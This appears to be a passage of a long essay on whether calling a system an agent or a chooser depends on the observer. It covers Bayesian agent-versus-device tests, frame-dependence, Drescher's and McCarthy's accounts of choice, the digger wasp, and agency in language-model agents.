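| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, 290 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, 940 to 1 |
| Took a slow route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, 98,000 to 1 |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device, 110 billion to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, 12 to 1 |

Running in circles is easy to describe as a habit but makes no sense as a way to reach any balloon. The route to the blue balloon took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but this balloon was so hard to reach that aiming for it was still a better explanation than habit.

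In the random run, the program gave "device" a probability of 0.92 because that description fit the moves slightly better than the other one. Both fit worse than treating every move as a fair four-way draw, which would have had a penalty of about 138.6. The program has no "neither" option, so a high probability doesn't show that a description fits well.

Two of the printed results also disagree with the costs beside them. For the circling run, the negative logarithm of the agent's probability should be 19.47, but the paper gives 19.40. For the run along the walls, it should be 25.46, but the paper gives 17.24. Correcting this second error would cut the odds from 110 billion to 1 to about 31 million to 1. Neither error changes the conclusion, and the figures for the magenta run are consistent.

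### The same path and a different observer

Suppose a second observer watches the triangle go to the magenta balloon and has a better mechanical model of it, which lowers the device cost from 18.16 to 9 (an invented figure). The agent cost is still 11.31, so for this observer the probability that the triangle is an agent is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>2.31</sup>), or about 0.09. Both observers saw the same moves, but the first was almost certain that the triangle was an agent, and the second thinks it is probably a device.

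The second observer's advantage is in information or concepts. Faster calculation alone would not produce it, because the program already weighs all its rules exactly. Writing down a rule that lists the triangle's moves after seeing them would not help either. Before the triangle moved, that list was only one of a vast number of possible lists, so it deserved very little weight. To reach a score as low as 9, the second observer must have had some reason to expect the right rule in advance, perhaps because she had seen the wiring.

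A predictor that foresaw every move from the triangle's wiring would have a device cost of zero. If its agent cost stayed at 11.31, it would put the probability of an agent at about one in 82,000. But this compares perfect knowledge of the triangle's mechanism with an uninformed guess about its goal. If the predictor also knew beforehand that the triangle was heading for the magenta balloon and never made mistakes, and if there were always a single best move, its agent cost would be zero too. The probability would then stay at its starting value of one half, because Bayes' rule treats "agent" and "device" as rival hypotheses and both would predict the moves perfectly.

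Orseau and colleagues also reported a run in which a real change to the observer had the opposite effect. The triangle seemed to be heading for the magenta balloon, but turned before reaching it and went to the green one. The observer first assumed that an agent would keep the same goal throughout. The agent description scored 92.14 and the device description 64.49, where a lower score means a better fit, so the odds were about a trillion to 1 in favour of a device. The team then allowed for an agent changing its goal, with a probability of 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*. The agent score fell to 30.30, and the odds became about 700 trillion to 1 in favour of an agent.

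The second observer had a richer idea of what agents are like, so it saw an agent where the simpler one saw a device. People likewise see an agent when they watch someone walk to the shop, stop, and go home for her purse. A more sophisticated observer can therefore find more agency or less, depending on whether its understanding of goals or of mechanisms has improved. Someone who imagines that a superior predictor would see people as mere mechanisms is assuming that only its understanding of mechanisms improves.

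Results from small grid worlds are weak evidence of how the method would work elsewhere, as Xu and Rivera (2024) pointed out in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. They tried a related measure on larger systems. It compares how likely a policy (a rule for choosing actions) would be if it were selected for pursuing a reward with how likely it would be if it were selected at random. They generated 10,000 random decision problems with ten states and four actions each, solved half of them, used random policies for the rest, and trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of policy apart. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state. Goal-directed policies did this less and kept more states within reach. A neural network was not significantly better than the much simpler logistic regression, so in this case the more powerful observer reached much the same verdicts.

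Xu and Rivera then fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on mathematics problems. Some copies received feedback on every token (a word or part of a word) in the answer, and others only on one or ten tokens picked at random. A classifier that used the models' internal activations learned to tell these copies apart on one set of problems, then correctly ranked models trained on another set by how much feedback they had received. Xu and Rivera call this preliminary evidence, treating sparse feedback as analogous to a distant goal. The experiment could not show whether sparse feedback makes a language model more of an agent.

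### When computing time costs nothing

The device rules in the grid world are crude, so Orseau and colleagues also considered a prior that covers every rule a computer could follow. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff had proposed this prior in the 1960s. It gives each program a weight of 2<sup>−*ℓ*</sup>, where *ℓ* is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs get more weight regardless of how long they take to run.

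One of these programs is a planner, which takes a goal, works out the best move in every situation and makes it. A planner with a goal is also a rule that takes inputs to outputs, so by this definition it is a device. Anyone who can describe an agent by its goal can therefore describe it as a device by adding the planner, which has a fixed length of *c* bits. This length is the same for every goal the planner can handle and doesn't grow as the agent does more. The device description is thus at most *c* bits longer than the agent description, so the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed 2<sup>*c*</sup> to 1, however long anyone watches.

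In these units, the evidence from the magenta run amounts to 9.9 bits. If the planner took 1,000 bits (another invented figure), the limit would be 2<sup>1000</sup> to 1, far beyond anything in the table. The limit matters only for long records of behaviour, such as a human life.

This means that the word "agent" saves at most *c* bits for a mind with unlimited computing power. Such a mind can run any program, so only the length of a description matters to it, and for a planner with a goal the two descriptions are almost equally long. People benefit much more from the word because, like Dennett's chess player, they also avoid a calculation that they could never finish.

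Such a mind would not necessarily be right to call people devices rather than agents. The description of a person as a device limits the evidence for agency but provides no evidence against it. That description is also a planner with a goal built into it, so a predictor that used it would still be using the engineer's goals to predict her. Anyone can also do the reverse and describe a device as an agent whose goal is to do exactly what the device does.

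McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, proved a version of this last point. They imagined a theorist who knows how a system would respond to every possible series of inputs, and who looks for a goal and beliefs about the surroundings that would make this behaviour the best possible. They showed that every system has at least one such combination of goal and beliefs, and that some combination makes the system's behaviour the only best choice if and only if the system is deterministic.

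The theorist can guarantee this result with a strange interpretation, in which the system believes it must act exactly as it does because any departure would make success permanently impossible. The engineer then drinks tea because she believes that drinking coffee would prevent her from ever succeeding, and the thermostat closes its switch for the same sort of reason. McGregor and colleagues suspected that it would "rarely if ever be fruitful" to explain a real agent in this way, but they had no formal test for which interpretations are better. They thought that studying agents with limited memory and other resources might lead to one.

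McGregor and colleagues described the result as a kind of "no-go theorem" and a challenge to the method of *Agents and Devices*, on which McGregor had also worked. If every system's behaviour fits some goal, fitting a goal isn't enough to distinguish agents from other things. They also stressed that a mechanical description of a system and a description in terms of goals are not competing hypotheses, whereas the earlier method treats them as such and compares them using Bayes' rule.

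So a mind without limits could describe anything as either a device or an agent. It would have as much reason to call thermostats agents as to deny that people are, unless it had some other way to tell good descriptions from bad ones. The length of a description is a weak test, since the beliefs that would make the engineer's tea a matter of life and death would take a long time to state.

Orseau and colleagues suggested also penalizing computing time, using a speed prior. Planning is slow, so a device that contains a planner then gets much less weight, and the limit on the odds becomes much weaker. But the penalty does not apply to the time their agents spend planning, and they noticed that almost everything might then look like an agent. As a remedy, they proposed counting the length of the goal twice, so that a 20-bit goal would count as 40 bits. They offered this as an example and did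 not derive it. With a different penalty, some systems would be classified differently.

The speed prior also gives less weight to programs that take longer to run on a standard computer, so everyone who uses it gets the same answer, however fast they think. Orseau and colleagues mentioned the possibility of a prior based on the observer's own computing limits and background knowledge, but did not construct one. With that prior, the score would depend on the observer's intelligence, but it would measure how useful the idea of a goal is to her, not whether the idea is true.

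### What the system would have done

A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe would look like an excellent agent if someone scored it by how well it stopped the water. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this example against *Agents and Devices*, which considers only what a system actually does. It also objects that the method can't recognise an agent that makes a single yes-or-no choice, because the description of its behaviour is already so short that attributing a goal to the agent can't shorten it.

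"Discovering Agents" proposes instead that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The rock fails this test because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. In the paper's main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can choose to go left or right. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. It gets the cheese with probability (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70 if it chooses right, and 0.30 if it chooses left.

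An experimenter can change the environment and give the mouse time to learn about the change. If she usually puts the cheese on the left, the mouse should start to go left. If she makes the floor so slippery that the mouse usually slips to the opposite side, it should set off to the left to land on the right. To find out what the mouse wants, she can arrange things so that its position no longer affects whether it gets any cheese. It will then stop responding to changes in the ice, which suggests that it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese. Dennett's Martians would have had to try changes like these to find out what the stockbroker wanted.

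This test doesn't depend on how hard the mouse is to predict. A better predictor might know the result of every experiment in advance, but it would be the same result the experimenter gets. The observer still affects the outcome, because someone has to choose which variables to measure and change.

Kenton and colleagues argued that a thermostat isn't an agent, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. But they counted the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. They said the same of most reinforcement learning systems, which learn from rewards, because the training process adapts but the finished policy usually doesn't.

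In a common design for such systems, one component, the actor, chooses actions using feedback from another, the critic, which estimates the reward. If the model includes all the variables, the method identifies two agents with different goals. If the model omits some of them, the method identifies only one agent. Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate. The choice of variables can also change what an agent seems to want. If a modeller leaves out the cheese and includes only the mouse's position, the mouse will seem to want to be on the right.

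However, choosing the variables doesn't make every answer correct. Kenton and colleagues described a case in which their algorithm identifies a single agent even though a person and a robot make separate decisions in pursuit of the same goal, which they considered a mistake and hoped to correct. They also rejected an actor-critic model in which only the critic is an agent, because it implies that the system isn't trying to influence its reward.

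### The four choices in a reference frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extended this point to every part of agency. Largely following Barandiaran and colleagues, they list four conditions for agency: the system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to pursue that goal. They argue that checking any of these conditions requires first making a choice that the system itself doesn't settle. Together, the four choices make up a reference frame.

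The simplest case is the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a person's stick may count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on what he is doing with it. Similarly, one can draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network or around only the last few layers, and this choice can change which behaviour counts as best for it. Critics could reply that different boundaries pick out different things, so it is no surprise if one is an agent and another isn't. Abel and colleagues accept that this condition may seem different in kind from the others, and don't base their argument on it alone.

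To illustrate the source of action, they contrast a bird that flaps its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks down. The wall's movement seems to start with the ball and its operator. They rely on Kenton and colleagues for the claim that judgements about where an action starts depend on the choice of causal variables, and that an agent can appear under one reasonable choice but not another.

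Any behaviour is consistent with some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. If a system's rewards are zero whatever it does, everything it does is equally good, so those rewards are consistent with any behaviour. An observer therefore needs a principle to decide which goals are meaningful, and researchers have used simplicity, usefulness and other criteria.

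Whether something adapts depends on what counts as a change. Suppose a program follows a fixed rule that maps each input to a different action. It adapts if a change in its actions is enough, but not if the rule itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency must be relative to a reference frame. They present this as a philosophical argument and say they have no mathematical definition of a frame and no formal proof. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which goes further than their examples support. The example from Kenton and colleagues allows many choices but not all, because an experimenter must be able to measure and change each variable, each variable's values must cover every possibility without overlapping, and no value of one variable may rule out a value of another.

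Physicists use "reference frame" in a similar way for motion. A passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the platform. Her speed depends on the frame, but it is not a matter of opinion and does not change with the observer's intelligence. The same could be true of agency. However, physicists have exact rules for converting speeds from one frame to another, and nobody has yet found such rules for agency.

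Dependence on a frame is therefore different from dependence on intelligence. Two equally good engineers may disagree about a thermostat's agency because one considers only the box on the wall and the other includes the people who designed it. They can resolve the disagreement by saying which they mean, without learning anything new about thermostats. A child and a superior predictor, by contrast, can use the same frame. Both can draw the boundary at a dog's skin and ask whether the dog will change direction if someone throws the ball somewhere else. The child has to throw the ball to find out and the predictor doesn't, but both will conclude that the dog changes direction.

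The observer's intelligence could still matter to the choice between frames. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose, but suggest that Dennett's intentional stance could provide a principle of preferring the frame with the most predictive or explanatory power. As with List's appeal to our best explanations, this would bring back the relative view only if "power" meant power for a particular observer.

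Recent formal work has mostly made the observer's choices explicit. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) take a physical system and a decision problem, and check whether the system's internal states behave like beliefs about the problem and its outputs like the best actions given those beliefs. They don't compare how well different descriptions predict, so the answer depends on the problem they choose but not on how good anyone is at prediction. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines an agent relative to several such choices, including what counts as outside the system, which of the system's states to group together, and how far ahead to look. It denies that this is "an arbitrary observer effect", because the choices specify what the claim is about, and it compares systems only when the choices match.

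*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises the separate difficulty that observers may have different levels of agency in mind. It distinguishes four levels and notes that most work based on the intentional stance starts at the lowest and moves up, while philosophers who discuss morality and free will usually assume the highest.

### Three classes of information processing

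Some researchers think agency should not depend on a frame at all. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object that Abel and colleagues' view makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself", and therefore not an objective feature. They also distrust definitions based on behaviour, since very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They propose looking at how a system processes information, and distinguish three classes.

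| Class | How the system treats its input | Simulated example | Response when the input switches back and forth |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Passes it on, perhaps scaled up or down, with no memory | A thermostatic switch | Jumps at once between two levels |
| II | Transforms it by a fixed rule that may depend on past inputs | A memristor, an electronic component whose resistance depends on its past voltage or current | Lags behind, and traces the same loop each time |
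| III | Transforms it by a rule that the system's own activity changes | A memristor that adjusts its own sensitivity | Lags more and more, and traces a loop that drifts |

Kagan and colleagues hold that belonging to Class III is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be an agent. They measured each simulated system's sensitivity and delay over time, and only the third showed the lasting drift that they take as a sign of adaptation. As they intended, anyone who repeated these measurements would get the same results, regardless of their intelligence.

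It is less clear that Kagan and colleagues' approach avoids reference frames. They list on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, but engineers use both terms for a thermostat that is either fully on or fully off. The switch in their simulation also changes on a timer regardless of its input, so it is a poor model of a device that responds to temperature.

The line between Class II and Class III also depends on what the observer counts as part of a system's state. The ordinary memristor's response changes as its internal state changes, but Kagan and colleagues put it in Class II because the law governing these changes stays the same. The self-adjusting memristor's sensitivity also changes according to fixed equations. The device therefore follows a fixed rule and belongs in Class II if an observer counts the sensitivity as part of its state, but it belongs in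 Class III if she counts the sensitivity as part of the rule, because the rule then changes. Abel and colleagues said an observer must make this choice before she can decide whether something adapts, and she would face it with a brain as well as a memristor.

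## What machines that appear to choose show

Few people would say that a memristor chooses anything. Many would say it of a chess program, at least until they learn how the program works, and this change of mind suggests an argument about people:

1. Once we fully understand how a program works, we are right to deny that it chooses.
2. A superior predictor could understand us just as fully.
3. If full understanding justifies denying choice to a program, it also justifies denying choice to a person.
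4. A superior predictor would therefore be right to deny that we choose.

Spinoza and Einstein would have accepted the conclusion, at least for free choices. It also fits the LessWrong post, if "right" means right for that predictor. People who think physics leaves some human choices open can reject the second premise, but only if fully understanding something means being able to predict exactly what it will do. List rejects the third, because he thinks we need to mention choices to explain what people do but not to explain a chess computer's moves.

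The computer scientists Gary Drescher and John McCarthy rejected the first premise. Someone who learns how a conjuror does a trick stops believing that he has magical powers, but someone who learns how the stomach works doesn't stop believing in digestion. The argument from machines depends on choice being like magic, but Drescher and McCarthy thought it was like digestion, and they described the process they took it to be.

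### Two robots at a junction

In *Good and Real*, Drescher (2006) distinguished situation-action machines from choice machines. A situation-action machine has stored rules that fix what it does in each situation. A choice machine represents several possible actions and what would happen if it took each one, then takes the action whose result it prefers.

Suppose two delivery robots reach a junction with a charging station at the end of each corridor. The left station gives 10 units of charge, and getting there uses 3. The right station gives 6, and getting there uses 1. One robot follows a single rule, "turn left". The other calculates that it would gain 7 units by turning left and 5 by turning right, so it turns left too. Someone could watch the junction for a month without noticing any difference between the robots.

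Then conditions in the building change, and both robots receive the new figures.

| Conditions | Gain from left | Gain from right | Rule robot | Comparing robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 10 − 3 = 7 | 6 − 1 = 5 | Left | Left |
| The left station weakens and gives only 4 units | 4 − 3 = 1 | 6 − 1 = 5 | Left | Right |
| The left station recovers, but a new carpet doubles the cost of the left corridor | 10 − 6 = 4 | 6 − 1 = 5 | Left | Right |

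The rule robot's owner could give it a better rule, such as "turn left if the left station gives at least 3 units more than the right one". This would work with a weak station but not with the carpet, because the 3-unit margin is right only if each trip uses as many units as it did before. The comparing robot only needs the new number of units for the trip.

An engineer who examined both robots would immediately see how they differ. The comparing robot contains a number that represents what it would gain by turning right, even if it has never turned right. If she changed that number from 5 to 8 under the original conditions, the robot would turn right. The rule robot contains no such number, so she would have to change its rule to make it turn right. She can predict both robots perfectly and still know that only one compares its options. An observer who had only watched the junction could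 confuse them. If choosing is the process that Drescher described, full understanding can show that a machine chooses, and the first premise is false.

In *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (Drescher, 2009), a talk about the book's ideas, Drescher argued that an agent can choose even if the outcome was fixed beforehand. His example is a simulated world whose program determines everything that happens. An agent in this world has fruit on one side and a cliff on the other. It goes towards the fruit because it works out that it would fall if it went towards the cliff. The fall never happens, but the agent's reasoning about the fall helps prevent it. An agent that did nothing because it reasoned that the future was already settled would usually get less of what it wanted.

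Drescher compared choosing to adding up a list of numbers, which a computer really does even though the numbers determine the total in advance. His book *Good and Real* makes the same point about a motor, which really exerts force even if earlier events determined that it would. Clark quotes the motor passage in a 2006 review with the same title as the book.

Incompatibilists won't find these comparisons persuasive. Many people think that choosing requires the ability to do otherwise, but nobody thought that a motor needed this ability to exert force. Incompatibilists can say that the comparing robot calculates which way to turn and never has a choice about it. But their objection is that the robot is determined, which doesn't depend on how well anyone understands it, so the objection doesn't support the first premise.

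### A table of every answer

The comparing robot's owner could run it through every possible combination of figures and store its answers in a table. If each of the four figures is a whole number from 0 to 99, there are 100<sup>4</sup>, or 100 million, combinations. Each answer is either "left" or "right", so the table would need only 12.5 megabytes. A table robot that looked up its answers would always turn the same way as the comparing robot, so no experiment with these figures could distinguish them.

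McCarthy, the American computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, thought that a machine like the table robot would have no free will. *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (McCarthy, 2005) compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe identically. The usual kind considers the moves open to it, while the other looks up its move in a table, which is feasible because the game has so few positions. McCarthy held that only the program that considers its moves has free will, so whether a system has free will depends on its structure as well as its behaviour. Chess programs already used tables for endings with five or fewer pieces, but he thought a table for the whole game was infeasible and conjectured that any successful chess program would have to consider alternatives.

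The philosopher Ned Block had used a similar case in 1981 to argue that a machine could hold an intelligent conversation by looking up its replies, without being intelligent. Someone who defines agency by patterns in behaviour, as Dennett did, has trouble explaining what the table robot lacks, because it responds to a weak station or a new carpet just as the comparing robot does. Stich's puppets raised the same problem, and here too the answer depends on what goes on inside the machine.

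One possible answer is that somebody or something made the choice earlier. The table is a record of comparisons that the comparing robot made when its owner ran it through the combinations. Kenton and colleagues treated the thermostat and its designers in a similar way. McCarthy noticed that people also replace their own deliberate comparisons with automatic responses, often through practice, because comparing is too slow. A learner driver has to think about whether to brake, but once she is experienced she brakes automatically. On McCarthy's definition, she isn't exercising free will when she brakes automatically, although she may have done so when she decided to learn.

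The table robot also shows where the argument from machines goes wrong about people. A superior predictor might have a table listing what the engineer would do in every situation she could meet, but that would not mean she produced her behaviour by looking it up. The predictor could have an equally good table for the comparing robot, which would still work by subtracting and comparing.

Limits on storage also suggest that people are not tables. If the building got a third corridor, the comparing robot would need two more figures, but the table would grow from 100 million entries to a trillion. People deal with situations that differ in far more than six ways, and no brain could store a separate answer for each. McCarthy thought quantities like these could make a philosophical difference, although he also thought a free agent could be very simple.

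### Greedy John

To show how simple, he wrote a theory of an imaginary man in a few lines of logic. Greedy John can do *A*<sub>1</sub>, which would leave him with $2 million, or *A*<sub>2</sub>, which would leave him with $1 million, and he always prefers the situation in which he has more money. So far the theory says what each action would lead to and which result John prefers, but not which action he will take. McCarthy then added a rule for any actor who has two possible actions, *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub>, in a situation *s*:

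Choose(*a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub>, *s*) = *a*<sub>1</sub> if the actor prefers Result(*a*<sub>1</sub>, *s*) to Result(*a*<sub>2</sub>, *s*), and *a*<sub>2</sub> otherwise.

With this rule, it follows that John does *A*<sub>1</sub>. McCarthy's main idea was that a deterministic process can use a non-deterministic theory as one of its parts. John's brain may have only one possible future, but to find the better action it has to use a description in which both actions are open. The results in this description are rough sketches, such as "John has $2 million", which leave out the position of every particle. List's diner also had two options under a coarse description, but psychologists used that description. In McCarthy's theory the agent uses it, and the agent's behaviour depends on what it contains.

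McCarthy called this simple deterministic free will. He deliberately left out consciousness, praise and blame because he thought it best to understand the simplest cases first. McCarthy (2000) had earlier written that free will comes in degrees. A car has none, a chess program has a little and a person has a lot. A typical chess program compares only the scores of its moves, whereas a human player compares the consequences of moves in detail and can think about her options as a set. She may notice that she has few good moves and try to get more, or try to leave her opponent with fewer.

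By this standard, McCarthy thought that almost no animal behaviour involves free will, but he wanted experimenters to settle the matter. He proposed a test in which an ape moves a lever to push a prize off the left or right side of a shelf. The prize bounces off six baffles, which send it either to the ape or to a rival. The ape can see the baffles, and the experimenter sets each one at random to one of two positions, so there are 64 possible arrangements. If the ape learned from 32 of these and then got the other 32 right without further trial and error, experimenters could reasonably conclude that it could work out where the prize would go, because an ape that had only memorised the right lever movement for each arrangement would not know which way to move the lever for a new one.

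An obvious objection is that this makes free will too easy to have, since a program with greedy John's two options would have it. McCarthy half expected the objection, and allowed readers to call it "imitation free will" if their philosophy required it. He had earlier proposed a stricter test in a 1976 draft of *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, where he held that it is legitimate to ascribe free will to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. "John chose *A*<sub>1</sub>" partly meets this test. We learn from it that he considered *A*<sub>2</sub> and would have taken it if it had paid more, as we would learn about a human investor. But when people say that an investor acted of her own free will, they often also mean that she could have asked herself whether money was worth caring about. Greedy John can't do this, so the example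 is better evidence that a machine can choose than that it can have everything people mean by free will.

### "Could" as a label in a search

A choice machine has to treat some actions as possible even though it will never take them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, tried to explain this in *Possibility and Could-ness*. He describes a planning program that searches for a path from its present state to a goal state. It labels states "reachable" once it has found a path to them. The program has to give this label to its own basic actions from the start, or it would have nothing to search. It then extends the label to the consequences of those actions. For example, if you can throw a rock, and a thrown rock would break the window, then you can break the window.

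Yudkowsky suggests that people's sense that they could do something is what running a search of this kind feels like. When the engineer decides between tea and coffee, she labels both as reachable, and each feels like something she could have. The feeling doesn't show that her future is undetermined, but it isn't a mistake about physics either, because in labeling both drinks reachable she wasn't judging whether the laws of nature would let her brain reach a different decision.

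The label can be right or wrong, so "could" describes more than a feeling. If the coffee cupboard is locked and she has no key, coffee isn't reachable, however strongly she feels that it is. McCarthy's earlier paper gives an account of what makes the label right, using an imagined deterministic system of three connected parts. The second part keeps a total that starts at 0 and never goes down. At the first step, the first part sends it a 2, so the total will never be 1. According to McCarthy, the first part could have made the total 1 but won't. Someone could check this by cutting the wire that carries the first part's signals and feeding in a 1 instead of the 2, which would make the total 1. The third part could not have made the total 1, because whatever it sent, the 2 from the first part would already have taken the total past 1.

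What a part can do, in this sense, depends on how the system fits together, so it would be the same for a better predictor. McCarthy mentioned superhuman Martians who work out a chess program's move by following its electronics, while a human opponent, because of her limits, can only say that it will make one of two moves. But the program itself treats many moves as open until it finishes calculating, even if the Martians have already finished. So the openness of a choice depends on the agent's ignorance of its own decision, not on the observer's ignorance.

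The observer has to decide where to cut the wires. If McCarthy cut them at a man's joints, he would have to say that the man can jump over a building, since some sequence of joint movements would take him over it. If he cut them at the nerves to the muscles, the man could no longer jump over a building, but he could ride a unicycle without ever having learned. If the cut were further in, where the man decides what to do, McCarthy would get the more ordinary answer that the man can't dial a secret telephone number because he doesn't know it. McCarthy thought each of these senses of "can" was useful for something, but that the word would become superfluous if the cuts went on until the man could do only what he actually does.

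Another of McCarthy's Martians looks at a meeting and sees two things, one made up of all the heads and the other of all the bodies. McCarthy answered that each head interacts much more closely with its own body than with the other heads, and will still do so after the meeting. He also argued mathematically that few systems can be divided into parts that exchange few signals, and that there is rarely more than one way to divide a system like this. This limits the choice of boundaries that Abel and colleagues called arbitrary.

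McCarthy's definition of "can" is too broad to define choice. By that definition, a thermostat can leave the boiler off on a cold night, because the boiler would stay off if someone cut the wire. But the thermostat doesn't represent this possibility or use it to decide anything. A choice machine needs both real options and a search that takes them into account.

Nobody has a complete theory of how such a search should work. Drescher said in his talk that his case depended on a theory of what would happen if an agent acted differently, and that he hadn't provided one. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* treats this as an open problem. A deterministic procedure will select exactly one action, so it is unclear what it means to ask what would happen if it selected another. Cutting a wire gives a clear answer for a robot at a junction, but whether it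 gives the right answer is less clear when other machines have copies of the robot's program and will decide as the robot does.

### The digger wasp

The strongest support for the first premise of the argument from machines comes from the digger wasp. The female paralyses a cricket with her sting and leaves it alive in a burrow for her young to eat. Before dragging it in, she puts it down at the entrance and goes inside, as if to check that all is well. This looks like sensible planning, but if an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance, puts it down and goes in to check again. In the usual version of the story, one experimenter did this forty times and the wasp never took the cricket straight in.

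The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish", from the wasp's Latin name, *Sphex*, for behaviour that seems intelligent but turns out to be a mindless routine. Dennett used the story in his 1984 book *Elbow Room* to express a fear about free will. We can see that the wasp has no real reasons for what she does, and perhaps a being as far above us as we are above her would see that our deliberations are only a longer routine. Dennett didn't think the fear was justified, but he thought it explained why people find determinism depressing.

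*Sphexishness and Capability*, a philosophical paper, says that the wasp gets caught in a rut that is glaringly obvious "to us", which already brings in an observer. Someone who had only seen undisturbed wasps wouldn't suspect a rut, just as the two robots at the junction looked alike until conditions changed. The experimenter moves the cricket to test whether the wasp's behaviour depends on what checking would achieve, and it seems not to. The wasp's failure is a fact about the wasp that a cleverer observer found, just as the champion found a fact about the *Brawl* player.

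A superior predictor would certainly find fixed habits in people. Some people, for example, take on too much work every year and are surprised each time. A complete understanding of a person would probably reveal many such habits that she and her friends had never noticed, but it wouldn't follow that everything she does is habit. To show that people are as inflexible as the wasp, the predictor would have to find that they don't respond to changes in what their actions would achieve. The evidence is plainly against this. The engineer, for example, buys coffee if the shop runs out of tea.

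A defender of the fear can say that her way of responding to changes must itself be a routine, and that there must be some change it couldn't handle. This is probably true of anything finite, including the superior predictor. But then "sphexish" no longer distinguishes wasps from anything else, and it is no longer a reason to deny that people choose. Hofstadter treated it as a matter of degree. He thought the wasp couldn't notice that she was repeating herself, and people often do notice.

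The wasp may not be as simple as the story suggests, either. In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) reviewed the story's history and the experiments on the wasp's behavior, and found that the results don't support the story's clear message. The French naturalist Henri Fabre first described the repetition in 1879, and the last experimental study Keijzer found dates from 1985. Fabre himself reported that wasps from another colony stopped checking after two or three rounds and dragged the cricket straight in. Yet cognitive scientists kept repeating the simple version as evidence that insects behave rigidly.

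Even the wasps that kept checking may have been acting more sensibly than the story suggests. A cricket that moves while the wasp is underground is a sign that something else is nearby, and checking the burrow again might be better for her than losing her eggs. Biologists would have to determine whether this explains the repetition. The history shows that people can believe they understand an animal when they have only heard a good story about it, and many of those who denied the wasp any choice did so because they understood her too little.

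### Language models that act

The same dispute now extends to systems that their makers don't fully understand. A language model predicts how a text will continue, and a chatbot uses one to answer questions. Since about 2023, developers have also built agents, programs that use a language model to plan, operate other software and carry out multi-step tasks.

In a 2023 paper, *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, Van Lier argued that a chatbot was not an agent in its own right. ChatGPT produced nothing without a prompt, and its users had to know what to ask for and which mistakes to correct. She concluded that the agent that wrote a text was a partnership of person and program, with the person in charge. Floridi had described these systems as agents without intelligence. Van Lier replied that the partnership was intelligent because the person was. She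 also objected that Floridi and Sanders's definition of an agent would include an earthquake, since an earthquake also causes changes in its surroundings. She held that some of what an agent does must be "up to" it.

Her argument about prompts applies less well to newer agents, which can take many steps after a single request. But she also discussed laboratories in which an AI system designs experiments and a robot carries them out, without needing a person at each step. She still thought it unclear whether anything was up to these systems. Their designers had largely decided in advance how they would form and test hypotheses, so one could call their work a high level of automation. The same worry arose with the wasp, and she leaves it undecided.

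A working paper from the University of Michigan, *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), makes a stronger case for agency. Joyce Chai, a computer scientist, and Peter Railton, a philosopher, updated it in July 2026. They list seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

- It represents its surroundings, its own state and the behaviour open to it.
- It has goals.
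- It estimates how valuable each possible behaviour would be.
- It selects and starts a behaviour on the basis of these estimates.
- It plans sequences of actions and monitors its progress.
- It learns when results differ from what it expected.
- It does all this more or less without outside control.

A system with the first four capacities would be very like Drescher's choice machine. Chai and Railton are willing to count a robotic vacuum cleaner and a sponge larva as agents with modest profiles because both use information to get something done, unlike a speck of dust blown around the room. They say that early versions of ChatGPT only reacted to prompts. They contrast this with an agent that, asked only to buy a cinema ticket, looks up what is showing, reads reviews, considers what the user has liked before, and buys a ticket.

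The cinema agent is only an illustration, so it can't show that such a system compares showings the way the comparing robot compares corridors. Chai and Railton's evidence that models can reason towards an action includes findings that models do better on tasks when they write out intermediate steps. They also mention AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and made moves that no human had taught it. But Drescher's account of choice depends on the ability to answer "what if" questions, which Chai and Railton describe as still relatively shallow in language models. They add that people still set most of these agents' final goals. However, McCarthy credited Greedy John with a choice even though Greedy John didn't choose to be greedy.

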